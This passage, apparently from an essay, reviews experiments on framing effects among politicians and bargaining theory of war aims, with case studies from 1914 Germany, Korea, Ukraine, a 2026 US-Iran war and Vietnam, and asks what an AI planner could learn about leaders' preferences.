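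The second problem gives clearer evidence of instability. Members chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers randomly varied which plan they presented as the existing policy. Among members, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was presented as the existing policy, and 34% chose it when the 5% plan was. That is a shift of 35 points, compared with 28 points among citizens.

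The supporting materials also compare members by their views on government intervention in the economy, rated on a seven-point scale. Those who opposed intervention were at most about six percentage points more likely to choose the 3% plan, and that difference was not statistically significant. Which plan was already in place would have predicted a member's vote better than the member's economic philosophy. Neither plan was obviously left-wing or right-wing, though, so philosophy might have more influence on a more divisive choice.

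Across the three countries, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose whichever plan was already in place. The margins of error overlap, so the article's summary goes too far in saying that politicians favour the existing policy more than citizens do. The gap comes mainly from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens chose the existing plan.

The third problem concerned patience. Participants chose whether a community centre would get $10 million in six months or a larger sum in two years, with the larger sum rising in steps from $11 million to $25 million. Among those who gave consistent answers, the average sum for which they would wait was almost the same, at $14.3 million for members and $14.6 million for citizens. But the researchers classed about half of the citizens' answers as inconsistent (presumably from people who would wait for one sum but not for a larger one),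 compared with only 30% of the members'. This is the best evidence in the study that politicians are steadier than the public. The setting may explain part of the gap, since members answered in interviews and citizens filled in an online survey, where people pay less attention.

### Reminders of the voters

Reminding politicians of their accountability to voters had no reliable effect on their answers across the three countries. In the loan problem, some members read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. The other problems included similar reminders. In the disease problem, the reminder seemed to make Belgian members more cautious and Canadian members bolder, but the samples were small and the overall effect was close to zero.

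In a larger experiment, Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States. The politicians' answers changed with the wording, like those of the members of parliament. Reminding them that they were accountable to voters did make them more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to run for re-election.

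The American result suggests that re-election, which is a constraint rather than a preference, can influence answers even to a hypothetical question about a disease. If an AI planner asked a president which settlement she would accept, her answer might already include a guess about the voters, and how much that guess affected her answer might depend on what she had read that morning. The planner couldn't use opinion polls to remove the effect, because politicians often get the voters wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and four others compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign policy elites consistently thought the American public more isolationist than it was.

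### Officers who fear losing face

Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) used real money and a game about war, whereas the experiments with members of parliament used imaginary money. His 77 "leaders" were on a course for senior executives at Harvard's Kennedy School. They were mostly high-ranking American civil servants and officers of about the rank of colonel, some of them candidates for promotion to general or admiral. He compared them with 64 adults from the Boston area of similar age, sex and education.

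Everyone first spent a few minutes writing about work. A third imagined a situation in which they might lose status among their colleagues, a third imagined gaining status, and the rest described a typical day. They then played the Island Game. Each player controlled half of an island and had 100 soldiers, worth 10 cents each. On every turn, players could stop and cash in their remaining soldiers, or commit up to 15 to an attack. Capturing the whole island would earn $200. Renshon rigged the game so that each round left the player worse off and nobody won the prize. The number of soldiers used measured how long a player persisted in a losing war.

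On average, players who had written about losing status spent more soldiers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon then divided the players by power, measured by how many people they had managed in their careers and by how powerful they felt. Power made no difference after the typical-day essay, but after the essay about losing status, less powerful players spent more than average and more powerful players spent less. Renshon concludes that power protects people from the effects of threats to their status.

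The protection seems to come from power more than from office. When Renshon compared his leaders with the Boston group, the pattern was weaker and the margins of error overlapped. The 141 people were spread over six combinations of group and essay, with only about two dozen in each. He also had no firm prediction beforehand about the effect of power, because earlier research pointed in several directions.

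Some players gave up more soldiers for the same island after worrying about their colleagues' opinion, so the number they gave up does not simply reveal how much they valued the island. An AI planner that inferred a leader's aims from her sacrifices could mistake a fear of humiliation for a strong attachment to territory. Renshon's result may not exempt heads of government, even though they are powerful. He points out that power is relative, and that leaders who believe their country is in decline may not feel powerful at all.

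### Whether discussion removes the errors

Leaders rarely decide on a war alone, and a colleague might notice that the president is reacting to the wording of an offer. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in three large experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. They studied three tendencies that can make people more warlike: taking greater risks to avoid a loss (as in the disease problem), valuing a proposal less because the adversary made it, and assuming that an adversary did harm on purpose.

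Groups showed all three tendencies about as strongly as individuals did. Neither putting one person in charge nor letting members decide as equals made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. "Groups don’t seem to make significantly better decisions than individuals do," Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). He added that people facing a loss may take even more risks when they decide together.

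That weakens the hope that months of argument in government will correct errors in the first briefing paper. But the experimenters assembled these groups for the study, whereas a cabinet's members know one another, have staff who can check a claim, and can wait before deciding. Time to think may help more than discussion in a group. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combine an experiment on time pressure, a survey, a study of Cold War texts and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They find that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. If so, the same leader could want different things from a crisis depending on whether she had an hour or a month to decide.

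Groups may also be slow to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups started with a higher estimate and revised it less in response to new information. The experiment tested beliefs, not preferences, but a side's minimum terms depend on its beliefs about the enemy. A government might therefore keep the same terms after bad news from the front simply because a committee had settled on its first impression.

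Records of real meetings suggest that advisers influence the outcome. Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. Because this was not an experiment, presidents who were already leaning towards force may have invited more hawks. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that presidents come to meetings with a complete ranking of outcomes and need their advisers only for facts.

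### Whether office-holders differ from the public

Individual experiments on politicians are small because few politicians will take part. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer therefore pooled 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and on ordinary people. The studies contained 162 treatments, which are randomly assigned changes such as a different wording. Kertzer compared each treatment's effect on elites with its effect on the public.

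The two effects differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%). At the usual threshold, about eight would look significant even if elites and the public never differed. After a standard correction for running many tests, 19 (12%) remained significant. Kertzer also compared the opinions of elites and the public on 1,504 foreign policy questions asked between 1975 and 2018. Much of the gap disappeared once he accounted for the demographic make-up of the two groups. He concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites make decisions.

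A weakness of this conclusion is that elites and the public will respond in the same way to a treatment that affects no one, however similar or different they are. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, looked for such treatments. They dropped 23 treatments, mostly placebos or nonpolitical ones, which left 139, and then merged similar treatments within the same study, which left 90. Only 30 treatments had a significant effect on elites, and only 28 on the public. (Their text counts the 30 out of 139, but their charts suggest that the total should be 90.) Of the 30 that affected elites, 19 had a significantly different effect on the public.

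So where something did move elites, they differed from the public 63% of the time, not 12%. The 63% is probably too high. In a small sample, an effect has to look large to count as significant, and some effects look large by chance. Choosing only the treatments that moved elites therefore favours those whose effect on elites the experiment overstated, and these will tend to look different from the public's response. Guntermann and Lenz warn that 30 treatments are too few for a strong conclusion. Kertzer's result survived their checks on which studies to include, but many of the experiments behind it could not have shown a difference, so finding no significant difference in 88% of cases is not evidence that elites and the public are alike in 88% of cases.

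The dispute matters less for framing than for other topics. Guntermann and Lenz separated out the treatments based on well-established psychological biases. Their counts imply that, before any correction, elites and the public differed significantly in 5 of those 24 treatments and in 27 of the other 66. Office-holders therefore seem most like everyone else in the kind of error that would mislead an AI planner about what a leader wants. The objection about treatments that have no effect also doesn't apply to the disease problem, because its wording strongly affected both groups.

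Experience alone may not remove such errors. Renshon cites research showing that professional traders are as overconfident as lay people, and sometimes more so, whereas weather forecasters are not. Forecasters get quick, clear feedback on their predictions, but leaders at war seldom do.

### What the tasks leave out

None of these experiments asked office-holders what they wanted from a war. In the disease problem, presumably everyone wanted fewer deaths, and the wording changed only how much risk they would take to save lives. Likewise, a president might want a lost province back however the enemy's offer is described, and the description might affect only whether she thinks the province is worth another offensive. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that wording affects minimum terms than that it affects war aims.

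Choosing between the two economic plans was closer to choosing between aims, because members had to weigh growth against debt, and many politicians care about both. Perhaps a third of the members chose according to which plan was already in place. But they knew nothing else about the plans, and nobody would ever hold them to their answers. A leader who has demanded the return of a province for ten years has probably thought about it much more than a member of parliament had thought about a 3% deficit.

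The use of imaginary problems may matter less than one would expect. Kertzer and four colleagues reran a range of political survey experiments for *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), and found no evidence that making a situation explicitly hypothetical substantively changed the results, but adding detail to the scenario weakened the effects. A real war involves a great deal of detail, so the wording of a single paper may influence a war leader less than it influenced the members of parliament. On the other hand, she has soldiers' deaths and public promises to justify, which the loan problem only faintly imitated.

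The participants were also some distance from the decision to go to war. Renshon says that even his leaders were several steps from a seat on the National Security Council, which advises the American president on war. In Canada in 2014, the governing Conservatives held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up only a third of the members who answered the disease problem. Sheffer's team gave each member one version of each problem, once, so their results cannot show whether a member would have given the same answer a month later.

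## Wars in which stated aims changed

Governments at war often announce one aim at the start and a different one a few months later. A leader's demands can change with the fighting while her preferences stay the same, so even after the experiments on wording, a change in stated aims doesn't prove that she never knew what she wanted. Political scientists who study how wars end have a simple formula for how far demands should move.

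### What a side will settle for

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon treats war as an expensive way of dividing something that two states both want. Let the whole stake be worth 1. If a side has a chance *p* of winning all of it by fighting, and otherwise gets nothing, and if the fighting will cost it *c*, then fighting is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c* = *p* − *c*

A side with a chance *p* of winning and expected costs *c* should accept any settlement worth more than roughly *p* − *c* and fight on if the enemy offers less. If a president goes to war for a lost province with a 0.7 chance of taking it and expected costs equal to 0.1 of its value, she will settle for 0.6 of the province. If several defeats lower her chance to 0.4, she will settle for 0.3, although she values the province as much as before.

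The enemy does the same calculation. If it agrees that her chance is 0.7, and its own costs are also 0.1, it will give up as much as 0.8 of the province to avoid a war. Any division between 0.6 and 0.8 then suits both sides better than fighting, which makes it puzzling that wars happen at all. One of Fearon's answers is that the two sides disagree about *p*. If the enemy puts her chance at 0.4, it will concede at most 0.5, but she wants at least 0.6. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) describes how fighting then tests these estimates. Peace comes when at least one side, finding the war going worse than it expected, has lowered its demands enough for the two to agree, which happens sooner if the fighting is intense.

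The term *c* makes a leader's preferences hard to learn because it measures the cost of fighting relative to the value of the stake, and therefore depends partly on how much she wants the province. If *C* is the cost and *V* is the value of the province to her, her minimum terms are *p* − *C*/*V*. The same fall in her demand could come from a lower *p*, a higher *C* or a lower *V*.

| | Chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Value of the province | Minimum terms |
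|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Her army does badly | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| An ally cuts off her fuel | 0.7 | 4 | 10 | 0.3 |
| She comes to care less about it | 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Her preference changed only in the last row. An AI planner given only her demands could not tell the rows apart. It would also need her staff's then-current estimates of the army's chances and the cost.

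A leader's demands can also rise when what she wants has not changed. The calculations so far assume that the enemy will keep its word. Suppose the president thinks it will honour a settlement with probability *q*, that a broken settlement is worth nothing to her, and that a victory would be final. She then needs a share of at least (*p* − *c*)/*q*. If *p* − *c* is 0.3 and *q* is one half, she demands 0.6. If *p* − *c* is 0.6, she needs 1.2, which is more than the whole, so no settlement is acceptable and she fights until one side collapses.

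Weisiger argues that distrust of this kind produces the longest and deadliest wars. A state that fears its rival will outgrow it expects the rival to break any bargain later, and needs an unusually large victory to prevent that. In rarer cases, leaders decide that the enemy is aggressive by nature and refuse to deal with its government. A leader may therefore demand the fall of a foreign regime because of a belief about that regime, without wanting to run the country.

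In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that leaders also consider what defeat would do to them personally. A leader who expects only to lose the next election will lower his terms when the war goes badly. But in a regime that represses some of its people without crushing all opposition, a leader may expect prison, exile or death after even a small defeat. He gains little by settling for one, so he may fight on for more, partly to buy off opponents at home with the winnings.

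Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that the political aim has to adapt to the means chosen to pursue it, which can change it radically, though it remains the first consideration. He also expected events in a war to alter the original aims and sometimes replace them altogether. He did not distinguish a leader who lowers her demands because her army is losing from one who comes to want something new, and the two are hard to tell apart in the wars below.

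### Germany in 1914

On 9 September 1914, five weeks into the First World War, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sent a secret memorandum on peace terms to Berlin. His aide Kurt Riezler had drafted it while German armies stood near Paris. Its general aim was security for Germany in west and east for all imaginable time. France was to lose the iron ore of Briey and pay an indemnity heavy enough to keep it from rearming. Belgium was to become a vassal state, Russia was to retreat from Germany's border, and a customs union was to put central Europe under German economic leadership. Bethmann Hollweg described the terms as provisional and left some demands, such as a strip of the French coast, for the generals to consider.

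The historian Fritz Fischer made this "September Programme" famous in 1961, in the book translated as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He argued that German governments kept its main aims until 1918, and that the programme collected ideas that industrialists, bankers and officials had discussed before the war. The industrialist Walther Rathenau, for example, had urged a central European customs union on Bethmann before 1914. In *War of Illusions* (1969), Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders had intended a war since at least December 1912, when the Kaiser discussed one with his military chiefs.

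Fischer's critics answered that a list written in September cannot prove what the government wanted in July. Gerhard Ritter saw Bethmann as a moderate whom the soldiers and public opinion pushed along. Egmont Zechlin read the programme as a weapon against Britain, which Germany could not invade but might shut out of the continent's trade. Niall Ferguson later argued that the large aims followed from Britain's entry into the war, citing Bethmann's offer of 29 July 1914 to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. But Bethmann was trying to secure British neutrality, so his promise is weak evidence of what he would have done after a victory. The December 1912 meeting that Fischer cited also has a weakness as evidence, since Bethmann did not attend it.

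The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides have been asking different questions. German leaders feared before the war that Russia, whose rearmament was due to finish around 1917, would soon be too strong for them. In Weisiger's account, this kind of fear of decline leads to larger war aims, and the aim of security "for all imaginable time" responds to it directly. Briey and the French coast look more like items that an official collected from the proposals circulating when victory seemed close. The evidence fits a lasting priority, from which leaders derived particular aims, better than it fits either a plan fixed in 1912 or a chancellor with no aims in mind. Knowing that priority would not have helped an AI planner much in July 1914, because it could also have justified a treaty with Russia.

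The French and British stopped the German advance on the Marne within days of the memorandum. In November, General Erich von Falkenhayn, who now commanded the army, told Bethmann that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain together. Bethmann's chance of winning had clearly fallen, and under the simple formula his minimum terms should have fallen with it. Instead, the government kept large aims for years. Goemans attributes this to the leaders' fear that a modest peace, after such losses, would bring down the political order at home. If he is right, an observer who inferred from Germany's persistence that its leaders strongly wanted Briey would have mistaken a domestic political constraint for a preference.

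### Korea, from the border to unification and back

American aims in Korea changed twice in about six months. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that the United States was fighting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the attack. On 15 September, MacArthur landed an army behind the North Koreans at Inchon and broke their invasion. By early October American troops were crossing the 38th parallel, the old border, and the United Nations General Assembly had voted for a unified, independent and democratic Korea. In late November the Chinese army drove them back. In the following months Washington went back to seeking a settlement near the original border, and the armistice of July 1953 left the dividing line close to it.

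The formula accounts quite well for the changes in American aims during the Korean War. The Inchon landing raised the chance of taking the whole peninsula, so Washington expanded its aims, and China's entry lowered that chance again. What American leaders wanted probably changed least. The United States had backed a UN plan for elections across all of Korea in 1947, so it supported unification long before it was willing to fight for it. The National Security Council's May 1951 policy statement kept a unified Korea as an ultimate objective, to be sought by political means, and separated it from the settlement for which the army was fighting.

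The Korean War also gives some support to the view that leaders form their aims from the options in front of them. State Department officials had been arguing since July about whether to cross the parallel. On 11 September, four days before the Inchon landing, Truman approved a paper allowing operations in the North on condition that neither the Soviet Union nor China entered the war. His staff had therefore written down the larger aim while the army was still confined to a corner of the South, and the success at Inchon made it feasible. If the paper had covered only restoring the border, Truman might have stopped there, though this can't be tested.

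Some would blame overconfidence. Micciche (2026), a US Army strategist, uses the term "victory disease" for the habit of fighting on after the original aim is within reach, and gives the example of Athens, which refused Spartan peace offers from 425 BC and eventually lost the Peloponnesian War. In the formula, leaders who do this have overestimated *p* or underestimated *c*. American officials wrongly discounted Chinese warnings in October 1950, but that mistake does not show that their preferences were unstable.

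The war also produced an aim that could not have existed at the start. Tens of thousands of prisoners in the UN camps said they did not want to return to North Korea or China, and Truman would not force them. The dispute delayed the armistice for more than a year, while soldiers kept dying along a front that hardly moved. Even a careful record of American aims made by an AI planner in the summer of 1950 would not have mentioned prisoners.

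### Russia's aims in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin said he aimed to protect the people of the Donbas, in the country's east, and to "demilitarise" and "denazify" Ukraine. He denied any plan to occupy it. His troops advanced on Kyiv but failed to take it. On 25 March a senior general, Sergei Rudskoy, said that the main goal was the Donbas. In July the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia's objectives now extended beyond the Donbas to Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in the south. On 30 September Putin declared Kherson, Zaporizhzhia and the two Donbas provinces part of Russia, including land that his army did not hold. In June 2024 he said that, for a ceasefire, Ukraine would have to leave the four provinces entirely and give up joining NATO.

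Analysts who agree on these events still disagree about what Putin wanted. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that Putin wanted to keep Ukraine out of the Western alliance, and that the invasion force of about 190,000 was too small to conquer the country. Others think Putin wanted control of Ukraine itself. They cite his July 2021 essay, which treated Russians and Ukrainians as one people, and Russia's rapid advance on Kyiv.

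The size of the force is not enough to determine Putin's aim. A leader with a modest aim would send a small army, but so would one who wanted the whole country and expected its government to flee within days. Much of the evidence suggests that Moscow expected a quick collapse. Applying the formula would require a reliable record of what Putin believed about his chances in February 2022, but no such record is available.

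The peace talks of spring 2022 also leave it unclear whether Russia's aims had changed. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who examined the drafts for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, concluded that the two sides had come closer to a settlement than most people realised. The drafts would have made Ukraine neutral and put off the question of Crimea, which suggests that Russia had reduced its demands after failing to take Kyiv. But Russia also wanted to limit Ukraine's army to 85,000 men, where Ukraine proposed 250,000, and wanted a say in whether the countries guaranteeing the treaty could come to Ukraine's defence. Russia might have asked for these things out of distrust, even if it wanted only neutrality, or because it planned to attack again later.

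The annexations are even odder, because they came just after Ukraine had routed Russian troops near Kharkiv. Putin's chances looked worse than at any time since the spring, yet he demanded more territory. This may be partly because a war has several stakes. Russia had less hope of installing a friendly government, but it held land that it could claim. Leaders who need something to show for their losses, as in Goemans's theory, would also behave this way. The annexations then made it harder for Putin to back down, because the Russian constitution has forbidden giving up territory since 2020. When a leader turns an aim into a constraint like this, after a few years it will be hard for anyone, perhaps including him, to say how much of his refusal to yield comes from the aim and how much from the constraint.

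### The American war with Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has an extensive public record, but the private records are closed. In his opening address, printed in full in Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), President Donald Trump promised that the United States would destroy Iran's missiles and the industry that makes them, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from destabilising the region, and make sure that it never had a nuclear weapon. Near the end of the address, he told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished.

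People disagreed at once about whether this last part was an aim. On the day of the speech, Dawn's *Trump vows to ‘annihilate’ Iran’s navy and missile sites* (2026) took it as clear that Trump meant to topple the authorities. Four days later Myre (2026), in *Shifting rationales for strikes on Iran*, thought the words sounded a lot like regime change, though Trump had not explicitly called for it. In interviews, Trump told NBC News that his "number one" objective was "decapitating them", but told The Washington Post that all he wanted was freedom for Iranians, according to Axios' *Trump delivers Iran messaging through exclusive interview spree* (2026). His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that the war was a regime-change war.

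The administration maintains that its aims did not change. In March, The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) called the objectives "unchanged, unambiguous, and consistent". On 1 April, The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) repeated the claim, citing 32 dated quotations from Trump and eight officials. The quotations repeatedly mention missiles, the navy and the nuclear weapon, but only three name all four aims. Four mention the militias, all of them on or before 10 March. The quotations are excerpts, so a speaker may have named other aims in the same speech, but the White House chose them to prove consistency. On 30 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters to write down the objectives that Trump had set out on the first night, and listed the destruction of Iran's air force first. Trump's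 opening address does not mention the air force.

In late March, Newsday (2026) counted five objectives for the Iran war from Trump, four from his staff, and three that the Pentagon and Rubio usually gave. Trump's fifth was probably protecting America's allies in the Middle East. *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (Salina Post, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists that as an objective he added in March and reopening the Strait of Hormuz as a prime goal by late August.

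| Objective | Trump, 28 February | Rubio, 30 March | Position by late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and their factories | Yes | Yes | Largely achieved, according to the administration |
| Destroy the navy | Yes | Yes | Achieved, according to Trump |
| Destroy the air force | No | Yes | Achieved, according to Trump |
| Stop support for militias | Yes | No | Officials seldom mention it |
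| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes, as the purpose of the rest | Still an aim |
| Protect allies | No | No | Trump added it in March |
| Iranians take over their government | He urged them to | No | Trump denied it was an aim in June |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | No | No | A prime aim |

Much of the stability the White House claims is in its means, such as sinking ships and wrecking factories, rather than its ends. Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out ‘Clear’ Aims for Iran Strikes* noted on 2 March that Trump's list of aims left open what success would look like in Tehran once the bombing stopped. On 7 April Trump announced that the United States had met and exceeded all its military objectives, but the war did not end, because the uranium was still in Iran and the strait was closed.

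Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed it to most shipping after the strikes began, which drove up fuel prices and created political trouble for Trump at home. On 10 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave movement through the strait as one reason for attacking the Iranian navy. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that by April Trump had made reopening the strait a condition of peace. *The great irony of Trump's Iran war* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes how the war's aims shrank from regime change to restoring the situation before it started.

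It is ironic that reopening the Strait of Hormuz became an aim, since the strait was open in February, but this is poor evidence that Trump's preferences changed. He presumably wanted the strait open then too, and had no reason to list it because leaders' lists of aims leave out what they already have. An AI planner that worked only from the four promises would have given no weight to keeping the strait open when it compared plans of attack, although closing it was Iran's obvious reply. To learn that preference, it would have had to ask what he wanted to keep as well as what he wanted to gain.

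Trump's wish to have the strait open is more settled than his other aims for it. The Associated Press found that he had suggested at various times that it would somehow become American territory, that the United States might charge ships a toll, and that it was already open. A plan that served one of these outcomes could rule out another.

Regime change is harder to judge. On 16 June, Trump said that he had never cared about it and that Iran had in effect undergone it because its first group of leaders was dead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump claims no regime change goal in Iran*. The next day the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. A demand to remove the Iranian government would have wrecked that agreement. On 24 November he told the New York Post that toppling the regime was "probably doable" but not his objective, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump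 says Iran war funding lasts through January*.

These statements are consistent with three explanations. The president may have hoped for an uprising in February and given up that hope when none succeeded, in which case only his beliefs changed. He may have welcomed the idea of a new government but never intended to make sacrifices for one. Or he may not have decided. Early in March, he said that he could either take over the whole thing or end it within two or three days, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran war messaging is all over the map* (2026). He seems to have been choosing among options, although a leader may also say such things to keep an enemy guessing.

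Scribner finds only the nuclear aim constant, and Trump repeated it to the New York Post in November. But the terms that would satisfy it have changed. Iran has about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, probably buried under sites that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025. On 29 May, Trump said that the United States would retrieve it and see it destroyed. The June memorandum called only for Iran to dilute it, and left most other details to sixty days of further talks. Trump claimed that the agreement achieved everything he set out to do and much more. Within three weeks, he had implied two different answers to whether leaving Iran with diluted uranium would count as success, so an AI planner that knew his aim could still be unsure of his minimum terms.

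The memorandum collapsed in July. Trump said he no longer wanted to deal with the Iranians, and on 14 July he restored the blockade of Iran's ports that the United States had first imposed in April to make Iran reopen the strait. In August he turned to what he called economic warfare. By September, negotiators in New York were discussing an exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Korea Times' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026). Neither restriction had existed before the war, so each side was now bargaining to undo something the other had done in order to win.

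Constraints are most visible in this last phase. In September, Trump thought that a deal could come after the midterm elections of 3 November. By 24 November he had told the New York Post that money for the war would last until about the end of January, and had acknowledged that the Democrats, who take control of Congress that month, could limit his military options. He also argued that stopping too early would turn a "total win" into "a loss". On 1 December he said that he was no longer seeking an agreement, while Iran's chief negotiator threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf unless the blockade ended (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran threatens Gulf oil exports*, 2026). Two days later, Trump said that the United States could end the war "very quickly", but did not explain how (Stephen N R, *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’*, 2026).

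Trump may have wanted a deal in September and not in December, as these statements suggest, but his estimate of what the blockade will achieve may have changed instead, or he may be holding out for better terms. Leaders have strong reasons to misstate their aims while they are bargaining. Confidential papers can sometimes show which explanation is right, as they have for the American war in Vietnam, but those on Iran will probably stay closed for years.

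### Counting changes of aim

The four wars in this section were chosen because their stated aims changed, so they cannot show how often aims change. The standard list of wars, from the Correlates of War project, records who fought, when, how many died in battle and who won, but not what each side was fighting for. Goemans traced the terms sought by Germany, Russia, France and Britain through the First World War, which took a chapter for each country.

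Weisiger's figures for wars between states over the past two centuries at least show which wars lasted long enough for aims to change. He counts a war as long if it lasted more than a year, and as intense if deaths accumulated quickly.

| | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% |
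| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% |

The median war lasted about four months. In most wars leaders had little time to revise their announced aims, and the typical war may well end with the aims it began with. This would be only weak evidence that leaders hold stable aims, because a leader whose war ends in six weeks never has to decide what he would do if it went badly. The First World War, Korea and Ukraine all lasted much longer than the median, and the war with Iran passed four months in June. They belong to the minority of wars in which an AI planner would have to keep checking what the leaders' aims were.

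A proper count would also have to settle whose statements to use. By the White House's account, the aims of the war with Iran did not change, but Trump's own statements had added at least two by April, protecting allies and reopening the strait. A count based on his statements would have to decide whether his appeal to Iranians to take over their government was ever a war aim, since only then could he have dropped it.

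## What American leaders said they wanted in Vietnam, in public and in private

Most of the confidential American papers on the Vietnam War are now open. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon employee, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that the Defense Department had compiled from its own files. The government has since published many other memoranda and meeting notes, and President Lyndon Johnson secretly recorded many of his phone calls. Readers can therefore compare what American leaders told the public with what they told one another.

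The United States was supporting the government of South Vietnam, in Saigon, against communist guerrillas called the Viet Cong, whom North Vietnam supplied and reinforced. According to Basha i Novosejt's *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* (2019), the United States had 23,300 military advisers in South Vietnam at the start of 1965. By the end of the year, it was bombing the North and had more than 184,000 troops in the South.

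### The official aim

In March 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent Johnson a report on the war. Its central sentence, which appears in *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964), was "We seek an independent non-Communist South Vietnam." The country did not have to serve as a Western base or join a Western alliance. McNamara gave two main reasons for this aim. The first was that if the South fell, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably come under communist control or adapt to it, and countries as far away as India and Japan would face a greater threat. The second was that the rest of the world regarded the conflict as a test of whether the United States could help a nation resist a communist "war of liberation".

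Johnson approved the report the next day. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sent the departments a secret one-page order to carry it out, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288* (Bundy, 1964). The aim was thus an internal instruction before Johnson made it the theme of a famous speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April 1965, where he said that the objective was "the independence of South Viet-Nam, and its freedom from attack".

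The administration's secret aim was almost the same as its public one, but it hid its plans and its doubts. The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers, reported that the administration began planning for open war in the spring of 1964, a year before it let the public know how deeply it was involved and how much it feared losing. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 9a*, the March order prepared the government for a deeper commitment, and the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of August 1964, in which Congress authorised Johnson to use force, prepared the American people.

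### McNaughton's percentages

John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, was McNamara's main aide on Vietnam. On 24 March 1965, two weeks before Johnson's speech, he drafted a plan of action that gave a very different account of what the United States wanted. The full text is in Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re* (1965). McNaughton divided the American aims as follows:

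- **70%:** to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage "our reputation as a guarantor".
- **20%:** to keep South Vietnam, and then the territory next to it, out of Chinese hands.
- **10%:** to let the people of South Vietnam enjoy "a better, freer way of life".

He added that the United States should emerge without "unacceptable taint from methods used". He wrote that it was not fighting to "help a friend", although staying would be hard if the friend asked it to leave.

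If the percentages are treated as points for achieving each aim in full, an outcome in which the United States keeps its reputation but South Vietnam falls to communists allied with China scores 70. An outcome in which the United States leaves in disgrace but South Vietnam somehow survives, free and out of China's reach, scores 30. Johnson said in his speech that the objective was South Vietnam's independence, and by that standard the second outcome is better.

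| | McNaughton's weights | Johnson's stated objective |
|---|---|---|
| American reputation intact, South Vietnam lost | 70 | 0 |
| America humiliated, South Vietnam independent and free | 30 | 100 |

An AI planner would rank the two results in opposite orders depending on which text it had read. Any weight on reputation above 50% reverses the ranking, so McNaughton's exact figure doesn't matter much. Besides discussing independence, Johnson said in the speech that the United States had a promise to keep, and that people from Berlin to Thailand relied on the belief that they could count on the United States. A planner that read the whole speech would have found McNaughton's first aim there, but no sign that it outweighed the rest.

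Leaders could not choose results directly, only courses of action with uncertain results. Let *p* be the chance that fighting on will save South Vietnam, and with it all three of McNaughton's aims, and suppose that failure means a humiliating defeat that achieves none of them. Fighting on is then worth 100*p* points by either standard. The alternative is to leave on terms that lose South Vietnam but save a share *g* of America's reputation. By McNaughton's weights that is worth 70*g* points, and by the speech's objective it is worth nothing. McNaughton's weights therefore favour leaving whenever

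*p* < 0.7*g*

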